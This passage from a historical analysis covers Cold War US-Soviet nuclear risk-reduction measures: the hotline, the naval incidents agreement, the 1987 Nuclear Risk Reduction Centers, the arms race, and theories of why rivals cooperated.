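On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Its satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was guessing from what he knew of American strategy, since the computer gave him no reason to doubt the warning.

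Article 3 fitted this case better than the American ones, because the warning system had detected something real and misidentified it. There is no sign that Moscow sent ATOM 222 or told Washington afterwards, although Brezhnev had complained to Carter about an American false alarm four years earlier. Neither government seems to have thought that reassuring the other was worth admitting such a failure.

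### Able Archer, November 1983

In November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed it was cover for a real attack.

Several facts support the view that the 1983 war scare was real. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he led the country. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior people in intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". A newspaper article reproduced in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* reports that Soviet aircraft stopped flying for about a week, and that on 9 November American reconnaissance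 found fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the episode in 1990 took the danger seriously.

Sceptics can cite a 1984 American intelligence estimate, which found that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, although it described their reaction to the exercise as elaborate. According to the National Security Archive (2014), some people doubt that there was a genuine war scare. The two sides largely agree that some Soviet forces went on alert, but disagree about whether the alert showed fear or ordinary caution. The records are good evidence that some officials were afraid, but much weaker evidence that anyone was close to ordering an attack.

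Neither government is known to have used the hotline. A leader who truly expected a surprise attack would not have trusted a denial, so this is weak evidence that Moscow was not very worried. Advance notice of the exercise would have reassured him just as little, and no agreement required it. Proposals in these years for new communication centers partly addressed that gap.

### Contacts cut and contacts kept

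*This Day In History* recounts that after the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter recalled his ambassador from Moscow and asked the Senate to shelve SALT II, the arms limitation treaty he had signed with Brezhnev. The United States also suspended its other military contacts with the Soviet Union. In late 1983 the Soviets walked out of talks on missiles in Europe as new American missiles began to arrive there.

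According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the delegations kept meeting for the naval reviews every year, even while Reagan was calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. The one interruption came in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's review from May to November because a Soviet sentry in East Germany had shot dead an American army officer, Major Arthur Nicholson.

The navies also kept their complaints out of the newspapers. The American navy stamped papers it meant to discuss at the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". A diplomat who attended two of the reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. The diplomat thought this was unheard of in arms control talks. The Soviet government had made no such admission over flight 007.

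| Event | Channel available | Channel used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East war, October 1973 | Hotline; 1973 promise to consult | Hotline for the cease-fire protest; letter for the threat to intervene | American alert went ahead; Moscow sent no combat troops |
| American false alarm, 9 November 1979 | Hotline with coded messages; 1971 agreement | Diplomats, after press reports | Quarrel over the tone of the American reply |
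| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Hotline | Hotline | Answer within about a day; neither side moved |
| American false alarms, June 1980 | Hotline with coded messages; 1971 agreement | Questions from Soviet diplomats | American assurances about human judgment |
| Flight 007, September 1983 | Ordinary diplomacy; INCSEA for the search at sea | Public accusations; naval protests | Soviet ships obstructed the search despite the rules |
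| Soviet false alarm, 26 September 1983 | Hotline with coded messages; 1971 agreement | None known | Petrov's judgment ended the alarm |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Hotline; no duty to give notice of exercises | None known | Some Soviet forces on alert; danger still in dispute |
| Yearly naval reviews, 1980 to 1985 | INCSEA | INCSEA | Continued every year; six months late in 1985 |

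## Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1980 to 1991

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, both governments had a hotline and ready-made code words for reporting a dangerous event, but neither had an office whose job was to use them. William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, had experienced one of these alarms, when a fault in NORAD's computers produced a warning of a large Soviet attack. According to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, published by the Stanford research institute CISAC, he later endorsed a joint center for preventing accidental nuclear war. One design he described had two stations. Senators Gary Hart, Henry Jackson and Sam Nunn had already made similar proposals.

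### A bomb that nobody claims

Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, worried less about computers than about third countries and terrorists. If a bomb hidden in a ship exploded in an American harbor during a crisis with Moscow, satellites and radars would have detected no missile, and the president would have to guess whose bomb it was.

On 10 March 1981 Nunn asked General Richard Ellis, the head of Strategic Air Command, to study how such an event might lead to war between the superpowers. Nunn went to Omaha in July to hear the staff's findings, most of which were classified. He told the Senate that both countries needed to get much better at identifying the source of a nuclear attack, according to the Congressional Record's *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83* (1982). He complained that arms control dealt almost entirely with launcher and warhead counts and the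 "bolt from the blue", a premeditated surprise attack.

Semenov had raised much the same danger at SALT in 1970, when Washington suspected that his proposal for joint action was aimed at China. Nunn named no country, and he mainly wanted the superpowers to identify the attacker together before either struck back.

On 13 May 1982 the Senate accepted his amendment ordering the defense secretary to study several ideas, including a multinational military center to monitor and contain nuclear weapons used by third parties, a forum for Americans and Soviets to share information about such weapons, and a better hotline. John Warner, a Republican senator from Virginia who had signed INCSEA as navy secretary ten years earlier, was a cosponsor.

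### The Pentagon's objections

In April 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger reported to Congress that he thought a multinational center in a neutral country was infeasible and a US-Soviet one premature. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), his reasons were that the Soviets could use a center to spy or spread false information, and that the center could become a "cumbersome, extra layer" that slowed decisions when speed mattered most.

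The Pentagon also objected on political grounds that a permanent center would give Moscow a legitimate channel for raising any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. In October 1973, for example, Brezhnev proposed joint action in the Middle East, and Kissinger did not want the Soviets there. A standing center would have given Brezhnev another place to press the demand.

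A second channel could also contradict the first. If the center sent a reassuring message while the hotline carried a threat, the other side would have to decide which to believe, as Kennedy had to with Khrushchev's two letters in 1962.

The objection about deception was weak, because an attacker could lie over the hotline just as easily as through a center. The danger of spying depended on whether Soviet officers would work in the same building as Americans. Delay was a serious problem only if leaders had to go through the center in a crisis. A center with fewer duties and no foreign staff would avoid most of these problems.

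Weinberger recommended four other measures, which Reagan adopted on 24 May 1983:

- a fax capability for the hotline;
- a direct link between the two militaries;
- fast data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital;
- an agreement among all countries to consult after a nuclear incident involving terrorists.

The Soviets were cool toward the military link and the embassy lines, but they were willing to talk about the fax machines.

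### Fax machines for the hotline, 1984

Talks on upgrading the US-Soviet hotline opened in Moscow in August 1983, a few weeks before a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. They resumed in Washington in January 1984, although the Soviets had by then walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe. On 17 July 1984 the two governments exchanged notes agreeing to the upgrade, which began working in 1986.

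The hotline kept its teleprinters, but the leaders could now also send maps, charts and drawings. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* specifies ordinary office fax machines of the period, which sent 4,800 bits a second over two satellite systems and a cable. At that speed, such a machine needed roughly a minute to send a page, while the original teleprinters would have needed about five minutes for a page of 330 words.

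The encryption worked like the old one-time tape, with the random data now on floppy disks. The Americans were to supply the disks for both sides until the Soviets could produce their own. The Soviets gave up little by accepting this, because the encryption was meant to keep out third parties, and the Americans were going to read the messages anyway.

### A smaller center

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group of former officials, including Ellis, Perry and James Schlesinger, who had helped order the worldwide alert of October 1973. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say its report came several months before the scares of autumn 1983, but the Senate committee dates it to 23 November, after Able Archer. The group recommended a center in each capital, open day and night and in direct contact with the other. Each center would also host liaison officers from the other side, as a first step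 toward joint staffing.

A group at Harvard Law School went further and proposed a single crisis control center where American and Soviet officers would watch for dangerous situations together, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Group at Law School Drafts*. William Ury, a negotiation specialist in the group, argued that cutting arsenals did not by itself make a crisis less likely.

In February 1984 Nunn introduced a resolution endorsing the working group's plan. The State Department preferred to wait until the administration had explored its own four measures. The committee approved the resolution anyway and argued that the secretary of state should run the American center because its staff might have to conduct delicate negotiations. The State Department eventually got the center, but there was almost nothing for its staff to negotiate.

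Supporters were lowering their ambitions too. Barry Blechman, a member of the working group, proposed a more modest plan with Michael Krepon in a report also called *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon 1986). They wanted the centers to begin as clearinghouses for information and advised against using them to settle disputes in a crisis. Leaders would still use diplomats and the hotline for that, while the centers passed on technical details, for example after an attack on a nuclear power plant. Blechman and Krepon hoped a permanent office would protect this work when relations turned bad, much as the navies' yearly reviews had survived the invasion of Afghanistan. They accepted that the Soviets might use the centers to deceive or gather intelligence, but thought competent officials could manage those risks.

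Soviet commentators were unsure what the centers were for and suspected American motives. Their doubts are understandable, since the plan grew out of an American worry about third countries and terrorists. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, Soviet leaders were preoccupied with a direct conflict with the United States, whose growing power they feared. Centers for discussing nuclear threats from third parties would not have eased that fear.

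Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to let experts study the idea of risk reduction centers. The experts met twice in 1986. At Reykjavik that October, the two leaders failed to agree on deep cuts in their arsenals but approved formal negotiations on the centers. The negotiations took three days, 13 January and 3–4 May 1987, according to the U.S. Department of State.

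Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan to limit Congress's influence on negotiations with Moscow. But according to CIA reports from the time, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the American delegation suggested various roles, including notice of military exercises, and the Soviets insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The reports are probably better evidence of what happened in the talks, since officials wrote them for use inside the government. Still, the administration had opposed a center with wide duties since 1983, so it probably did not push hard for one.

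### The agreement of 15 September 1987

Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement at the White House. In the transcript published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan called it the first new direct channel between the capitals since the hotline and said it could help verify future arms control agreements. Shevardnadze hoped it would be a prelude to cuts in nuclear arsenals. Reagan and Shevardnadze both thanked Nunn and Warner.

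Friedersdorf (1988) sent the full text of the agreement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva with *Letter Dated 8 March 1988*. The agreement has seven short articles. Each country sets up a center in its own capital, under its own government's control, and staffs it as it sees fit. Representatives of the centers meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers are working. The agreement took effect on signature, and either side can leave with twelve months' written notice.

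| What Nunn's resolution suggested | What the governments agreed in 1987 |
|---|---|
| Plan for nuclear incidents caused by third parties | No provision |
| Keep in close contact during such incidents | No duty; voluntary messages possible |
| Share information about terrorists seeking nuclear weapons | No duty; voluntary messages possible |
| Share information about military activities that might alarm the other side | Notice of certain ballistic missile launches |
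| Discuss nuclear doctrines and forces | Yearly meeting on the running of the centers |

Protocol I requires the centers to transmit two kinds of ballistic missile launch notice. The 1971 agreement already required notice of launches toward the other country, and INCSEA required notice of launches that could endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. The protocol therefore changed how these notices were sent without requiring either government to announce anything more.

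The 1987 agreement that created the centers also left emergency notices on the hotline, and its list of notifications omits the six coded messages of 1976. According to the State Department, the centers have no crisis management role and do not replace the hotline or ordinary diplomacy.

Either government could, however, send other messages through the centers "as a display of good will". Had the centers existed in November 1979, an official could have sent one after that month's false alarm without involving the president. The protocol also kept messages confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise, which made it less embarrassing to admit a fault. But a government could still keep quiet, as both had done after false alarms.

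### One launch notice, from Moscow to Washington

The equipment described in Protocol II closely resembled that of the upgraded hotline but used separate circuits. Suppose that in 1989 the Soviet Union plans to fire a missile from Kazakhstan into the Pacific beyond Kamchatka.

1. **Drafting.** The missile forces tell the center in the defense ministry when and where they plan to launch and where the missile should land. An officer there puts these details into the agreed format, in Russian.
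2. **Warning the other operator.** The two centers share a "secure orderwire", a typed link between operators, with Russian and English keyboards, screens and a printer that keeps a record. The Moscow operator uses it to tell Washington that a message is coming.
3. **Encryption.** A microprocessor encrypts the page with random data from a floppy disk. The Soviet embassy has already given the Americans the matching data.
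4. **Transmission.** The signal travels over Intelsat or over Statsionar, a Soviet satellite system. Each country has to keep both circuits ready to send and receive at the same time.
5. **Receipt.** The machine in Washington decodes the page and prints it. The operators can sort out any problem over the orderwire.
6. **Translation and delivery.** The American staff, in a secured room on the seventh floor of the State Department, translate the notice and send it to the agencies that need it, including the military.
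7. **Comparison.** The warning officers check the launch against the notice when a satellite detects it.

The president does not have to approve any of this, and a standard form leaves little room for a quarrel about tone like the one that followed Brezhnev's complaint in 1979. But the notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the sensors, and neither protocol regulates how a government passes on a message after its center receives it.

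### Three more agreements

At the Moscow summit on 31 May 1988, the two governments closed the main gaps in the 1971 rule on launch notices. Each had to notify the other through the centers at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area.

The new rule would have covered the four Soviet missiles from the Kuril Islands that set off an American threat conference in March 1980, as well as the routine Soviet tests from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka. It did not cover rockets that carried satellites, although a sensor may have trouble telling such a rocket from a missile soon after launch.

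On 12 June 1989 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed an agreement on dangerous military activities. It extended the approach of INCSEA to forces on land and in the air. It dealt with four kinds of incident:

- troops, ships or aircraft entering the other country's territory by mistake or in distress;
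- lasers used in a way that could injure people or damage equipment;
- interference with operations in areas where both sides had agreed to take special caution;
- interference with the other side's command networks.

The agreement set out how local commanders would contact each other and created a joint military commission that would meet every year. If both sides followed the rules, officers on the spot could now resolve an incident such as a pilot straying across a border. But like INCSEA, the agreement could do nothing about a deliberate clash, such as the ramming in the Black Sea the year before.

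The third agreement, reached on 23 September 1989 at the same Jackson Hole meeting that produced the statement on innocent passage, concerned exercises. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* requires the two governments to give at least 14 days' notice, through the centers, of one major strategic forces exercise a year that includes heavy bombers. The Soviets had resisted giving notice of exercises through the centers in the earlier talks, so this was a small change in their position. The agreement would probably not have covered a staff exercise like Able Archer.

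### What the messages were about

The centers opened on 1 April 1988. FAS counts 1,800 messages between the two countries that year in support of two agreements. That is six or seven a day, far more than the hotline had ever carried in an ordinary year.

The two agreements appear to be the new launch agreement and the INF Treaty of December 1987, which abolished a class of missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union tested far fewer than 1,800 long-range missiles a year, so most of the messages must have concerned the treaty, which required notices about inspections and compliance. The centers therefore mainly served arms limitation from their first year.

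The centers could still have reduced the risk of war indirectly. Verifying a treaty that removes missiles is useful in itself, and frequent messages give operators practice and expose equipment faults before an emergency. Embassies could also have delivered the notices, but more slowly, and a daily stream of inspection messages would have burdened diplomats.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have been effective against miscalculation, but admit there is little public evidence that they are the reason no unintended war occurred. They also note that the number of messages does not measure risk, which depends on who reads the messages and how they react. Their best example of a center explaining a military move comes from 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

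The strongest argument that the centers directly reduced risk in the years up to 1991 is that they carried launch notices. Most of the credit for any reduction belongs to the 1988 agreement, which required the notices, while the centers delivered them quickly and in a form both sides recognized. Both sides still relied on the hotline and the 1971 agreement to deal with a nuclear explosion of unknown origin, the problem Nunn had originally raised.

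## The arms race alongside the agreements, and why both went on

By the end of 1987 the two governments had a hotline, a duty to report nuclear accidents, rules for ships that met at sea, and a plan to open an office in each capital for exchanging notices. They also had more long-range nuclear warheads than ever before.

### The race in numbers

The table gives two warhead counts. The stockpile includes every warhead a country had built and not yet retired. Strategic warheads are those on bombers and missiles that could reach the other country.

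| Year | US stockpile | Soviet stockpile (estimate) | US strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 | 4,050 | 608 |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 | 7,873 | 2,550 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 | 10,608 | 7,488 |
| 1987 | 23,575 | 43,000 | 13,173 | about 10,620 |

The American stockpile figures are official, from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet stockpile figures are estimates by two American researchers, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The American strategic figures come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The Soviet strategic figures come from Norris and Cochran's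 1997 update, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*.

In 1963 the United States had between six and seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in 1978 and grew until 1986. The American total had been falling since 1967, mainly because the United States was scrapping short-range weapons such as nuclear artillery shells, so the decline is weak evidence of restraint. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists 21,151 of these non-strategic warheads in 1963 and 8,535 in 1987. Over the same years, strategic warheads, including spares, more than doubled from 7,098 to 14,955.

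The Soviet stockpile figures are the least reliable, because Moscow published almost nothing about its forces. CNDP India's table gives a peak of 45,000 warheads in 1986. NTI's *Russia Nuclear Overview* puts the peak at about 40,000, and HumanProgress' *Nuclear Arsenals Dwindle* gives 40,159, so the 43,000 for 1987 is probably several thousand too high. The Pentagon also published lower strategic counts than Norris and Cochran. It counted 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972, and 9,200 and 6,000 at the start of 1980. Norris and Cochran think the Pentagon understated the number of bomber weapons because the real number would have revealed too much about American war plans. By either count, both countries' strategic forces grew after the agreements of 1971 and 1972.

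### Several warheads on one missile

The number of U.S. strategic missiles and bombers fell from 2,167 in 1972 to 2,001 in 1987. The extra warheads came mostly from fitting missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). A missile with MIRVs carries a small steerable platform that releases its warheads one after another, each toward a different target.

The first American land-based missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads went on alert on 19 August 1970, and the first submarine armed with such missiles left on patrol on 31 March 1971. By Norris and Cochran's count, the 656 American submarine missiles carried 656 warheads at the end of 1970. In 1978 the same number of missiles carried 5,120. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. At the end of 1972 it had 1,547 land-based long-range missiles with one warhead each, and at the end of 1979 it had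 1,398 missiles with 4,186 warheads.

MIRVs also made a false alarm more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 can destroy about 500 silos, but then has no missiles left in his own silos while his rival has 500. If every missile carries three warheads, he can cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Striking first then looks advantageous, so a government that sees warning of an attack has more reason to launch before the warheads arrive.

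Submarines at sea weakened this logic, because an attacker could not find them all. In 1979 American submarines carried more warheads than American bombers and land-based missiles combined had carried in 1963. Still, Americans worried in the late 1970s about a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet strike could destroy their land-based missiles.

Both sides also kept many weapons ready to fire. Norris and Cochran estimate that about 7,250 American strategic weapons were on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981. Missiles on alert could launch within minutes, and bombers could take off within about fifteen minutes. More than 80 percent of Soviet land-based long-range missiles were also on alert, but Soviet bombers were not. None of the four accident-prevention agreements limited how many weapons could be on alert.

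### What the treaties limited

Three arms limitation agreements belong to the same years.

| Agreement | Signed | What it limited | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Defenses against missiles: two sites for each country, with at most 100 interceptors at each (one site each under a protocol of 1974) | All offensive weapons |
| Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972, for five years | The number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | Warheads per missile, accuracy and bombers |
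| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Long-range missiles, bombers, and missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses to slow the building of missiles. If one country can shoot down many incoming warheads, the other will want more warheads so that enough get through. Defenses also make a first strike more tempting, since the attacker's interceptors only have to stop the few missiles that survive it. American planners had wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet defenses. After 1972 there were hardly any defenses to overwhelm, but the United States had already begun to deploy MIRVs and did not stop.

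The Interim Agreement let both sides keep adding warheads. It froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could count those but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Either side could replace an old missile in its silo with a new one that carried several warheads. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), an article on the Soviet build-up, multiple warheads made the large Soviet increase of the 1970s possible. SALT II, the treaty that the Senate shelved after the invasion of Afghanistan, would have limited them only moderately.

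The INF Treaty went further than either, because it abolished a whole class of weapons and provided for inspections. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. These were a small part of the two arsenals, which together held about 24,000 strategic warheads. Each side could also remove and keep a missile's nuclear device before destroying the missile. Kristensen and Norris note in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that arms control agreements have traditionally not required either country to destroy warheads.

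Still, the treaty probably did more to prevent accidental war than its size suggests. American missiles in West Germany could have reached the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, a third of the time an intercontinental missile took. By removing them, the treaty gave Soviet officers more time to recognize a false alarm.

### What enemies have in common

Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of the hotline, and Morton Halperin gave the classic explanation of why the two coexisted in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, or cheaper to prepare for. Two governments with opposing aims in Berlin can still both want to keep a faulty radar from starting a war.

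Schelling and Halperin left open whether the most promising measures would involve cutting forces, increasing them or simply deploying them differently. A government that hides its missiles in submarines has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, because it can wait and still strike back. By this reasoning, a country could both build submarines and install a hotline to make accidental war less likely.

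Some of the arms race fits this description, most clearly the early missile submarines. MIRVs on land-based missiles do not, because they made both sides' silos more attractive targets. Schelling and Halperin's argument therefore explains why enemies could cooperate to prevent accidents and why some of the weapons they built did no harm, but it doesn't explain why the two countries went on to build weapons that increased the danger they had agreed to reduce.

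### When the rival gains more

Realists would add that a shared interest is not enough, because each side also asks who benefits more. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a government gains from a deal and W is what its rival gains. The number k, always above zero, measures how much the government minds the gap between the two gains. U is what the deal is worth to the government after accounting for that gap, and the government will sign if U is positive.

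Suppose both sides gain 5. The gap is zero, so U is 5 whatever the value of k, and the government signs however much it cares about its rival's gains. Now suppose the government gains 5 and the rival gains 8. If k is 1, U is 5 − 3 = 2, and the government signs. If k is 2, U is 5 − 6 = −1, and it refuses a deal that would have left it better off. It refuses whenever k is above 5/3.

Rearranging the formula shows that U is positive as long as W is smaller than V(1 + k)/k, which limits how much inequality a government can accept. With k at 1, the rival may gain up to twice as much as the government, and with k at 2, up to one and a half times as much. As k grows, the limit moves toward equal gains but never falls below them.

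Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, higher over security than over trade, and higher when a rival could turn its gains into power. On all three grounds, the Soviet Union and the United States should have had about as high a k as any two countries. The formula then predicts that they would sign agreements whose benefits were nearly equal and have great trouble reaching any others.

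The accident-prevention agreements did not clearly favor either side. The hotline gave each side four teleprinters, the 1971 agreement placed the same duties on both, and even under INCSEA nobody could easily have shown that one side had come out ahead.

By contrast, the two sides failed to agree on a ban on MIRVs. At the SALT talks in Vienna in 1970, the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Americans had already tested theirs, so a testing ban would have preserved their lead. The Soviets, who had not tested any, proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that allowed further tests. Each proposal favored the side that made it, and the other side rejected it.

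Even the freeze on launchers caused a quarrel over who had gained. By American count it left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. Nixon's officials defended the gap by pointing to the American lead in warheads and bombers. Senator Henry Jackson, who would later propose a joint center to prevent accidental war, objected to the gap in launchers. In September 1972 he won an amendment asking the president not to accept limits lower than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty.

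The two arsenals were so different that a fair deal could look unfair to both sides. Suppose a treaty would give each side 5, but each government, unsure of the other's forces, believes its rival will gain 8. If k, the weight each puts on the gap in gains, is 2, both calculate 5 − 2 × (8 − 5) = −1 and refuse. This mistake was hardly possible with the hotline, which gave each side four teleprinters.

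A serious weakness of the formula is that nobody can measure k. If two governments sign, a realist can say the gains were equal or k was low, and if they refuse, he can say k was high. The SALT talks offer a partial test because the same governments negotiated different subjects in the same years. The delegations settled the accident measures in little more than a year and never settled MIRVs. That agrees with Grieco, but the two subjects differed in other ways too. A limit on warheads would have needed inspectors, taken work from weapons laboratories and denied the armed services a new missile.

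### Why the gap may matter less

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains matter much less once there are more than two states. If there are only two states and each cares only about the gap between them, they can't cooperate, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. If there is a third state, two of them can make a deal that lets both gain relative to the third. With many states, one partner's extra gain matters little because each state has so many others to compare itself with.

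Snidal's argument helps least with strategic weapons. Only two states mattered there for most of the Cold War, so the argument implies that concern about the gap should have been near its strongest. The Soviet proposal of 1970 for joint action against a third country does look like an attempt to gain together at that country's expense, but Washington had the proposal removed.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) is more useful. He assumed that states care only about their own welfare and asked when a gap in gains could still hurt them. In his model, two states first decide whether to cooperate economically, and then either can attack the other. If fighting does a state little enough harm, the one that gained more can use its advantage to win, so the other refuses to cooperate. If fighting does too much harm, neither can exploit the gap, and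 the two cooperate despite it.

In Grieco's terms, Powell makes k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depend on what a rival can do with its lead. That accounts well for the accident-prevention agreements. A government that gained slightly more from a hotline could do nothing with the difference, and nuclear weapons had made war ruinous anyway. But the same reasoning makes the arms race harder to explain, because if war was too destructive to fight, a few thousand more warheads should not have mattered either.

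The arithmetic of MIRVs suggests why the arms race and the agreements went on together. Both governments believed that war would be ruinous only as long as their own forces could survive an attack, and each kept building partly to make sure they could. This ability to survive, which they were competing over, also made it safe for them to cooperate. Military services and manufacturers also wanted new weapons for reasons that had little to do with the rivalry, and none of these models includes those reasons.

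### Professionals and lessons

Sean Lynn-Jones titled his 1985 article on INCSEA *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, although the agreement had not removed any ships. He credits its success to both navies' clear interest in avoiding collisions, direct talks between naval officers and the lack of publicity. His account adds to Grieco's formula the point that negotiators can reach gains of 5 and 5 by leaving terms out of a deal until it is balanced, which is easier when newspapers are not comparing each side's gains.

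It also suggests how two seemingly conflicting policies can coexist for decades. Admirals discussed close passes, while other officials decided how many warheads to put on a missile. Nobody in either capital ever had to choose between a signal book for destroyers and a new submarine, or explain how the two fitted together.

Joseph Nye explained the agreements as a result of learning. In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), he distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to its existing goals, from complex learning, in which it sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities. He found that the two governments had come to largely agree on how destructive a nuclear war would be and on the need to keep control of the weapons, but agreed much less on what forces deterrence required. He also found that cooperation had gone furthest on the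 questions where they agreed.

The dates support his view. Each of the four agreements followed one or more scares: the Cuban missile crisis before the hotline, worries about unauthorized launches and third countries before the 1971 agreement, collisions before INCSEA, and false alarms before the centers. Some of the learning did not require an agreement. In 1962 the Pentagon publicly described its new electronic locks for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviets would install their own.

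But most of this was simple learning, in which both governments found better ways to avoid an unwanted war while keeping the goal of matching or outbuilding the other. That is why they could learn so much about accidents without slowing the arms race. The lessons did not always last, as Moscow's silence about its own false alarm in 1983 suggests.

### Cheap promises

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that governments signed these agreements because they had to give up and spend almost nothing. None of the agreements took a weapon out of service, and the hotline cost a tiny fraction of the price of one missile submarine.

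The agreements required little of either side, partly because negotiators had dropped the more demanding proposals, such as joint systems against accidental launches and limits on submarine patrols. INCSEA still stopped Soviet captains from harassing carriers, a practice their commanders had found useful. Moscow took two and a half years to answer the American offer of talks, which suggests that it saw drawbacks in an agreement.

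An inexpensive agreement can still be valuable. Suppose a hotline reduces the chance of nuclear war by one in a million each year, and such a war would kill a hundred million people. The hotline then saves an average of a hundred lives a year for the price of some cable and teleprinters. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why a government might sensibly sign an agreement that will probably never prevent a war.

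The objection is more convincing about what happened after the governments signed. A government that has given up little by signing has little reason to make an effort to comply, and both governments kept silent about their false alarms.

### The good years

Relations between the superpowers improved in the early 1970s, during the period known as détente. The Accidents Measures Agreement and INCSEA both date from those years. Perhaps good relations produced both the agreements and the calm that followed, and the agreements themselves did little.

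Détente explains a good deal about when the agreements were signed but less about why some of them lasted, since the naval reviews and the work on the hotline continued after détente ended.

Two agreements from 1973 also suggest that good relations alone were not enough. The admirals improved INCSEA with a protocol in May, and the leaders signed a broad promise to consult in June, but both governments ignored that promise in October. The promise did worse than the admirals' rules even though relations were equally good for both. It was vaguer and concerned much bigger stakes, and those differences probably mattered more than the general mood.

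Even so, we cannot separate the effects completely, because two of the four agreements were made in the same short period, and no comparable pair of nuclear rivals went through those years without any such agreements.

### Safer rivalry, bolder rivals

People who feel safer sometimes take more risks. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that the more confident both sides are that neither will start a nuclear war, the freer they may feel to fight smaller ones. An agreement that prevents accidents could have the same effect. A president who can explain himself to Moscow within minutes might send a fleet that he would otherwise have kept in port.

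The hotline might have encouraged leaders to take more risks, such as Johnson's order to the Sixth Fleet in June 1967 or the worldwide alert of October 1973. But leaders had taken such risks before they had a hotline, and nothing after 1963 was clearly more dangerous than the Cuban crisis. The Americans also meant the 1973 alert to alarm Moscow, so a channel for reassurance is unlikely to have encouraged it.

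INCSEA is the most direct test of whether safety made crews bolder, because it regulated the risky behavior itself. If it had, harassment should have grown once the rules were in place. The available evidence, mostly from American officers, suggests the opposite, although the incident counts are poor.

Bolder behavior would also have had to increase a lot to cancel the benefit. If an agreement halves the chance that a confrontation leads to war, the number of confrontations must double before the total danger returns to its old level. Leaders with a hotline may have pushed a little harder, but there is no sign that it led them into twice as many crises. The objection applies better to a deliberate contest such as the 1988 ramming in the Black Sea, in which each government seems to have been confident that the other would not start shooting.

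### Agreements in place of limits

The last objection, a political one, is that a narrow agreement lets leaders announce progress, so the public relaxes and the pressure for real cuts fades. Some governments without nuclear weapons still distrust risk reduction for this reason.

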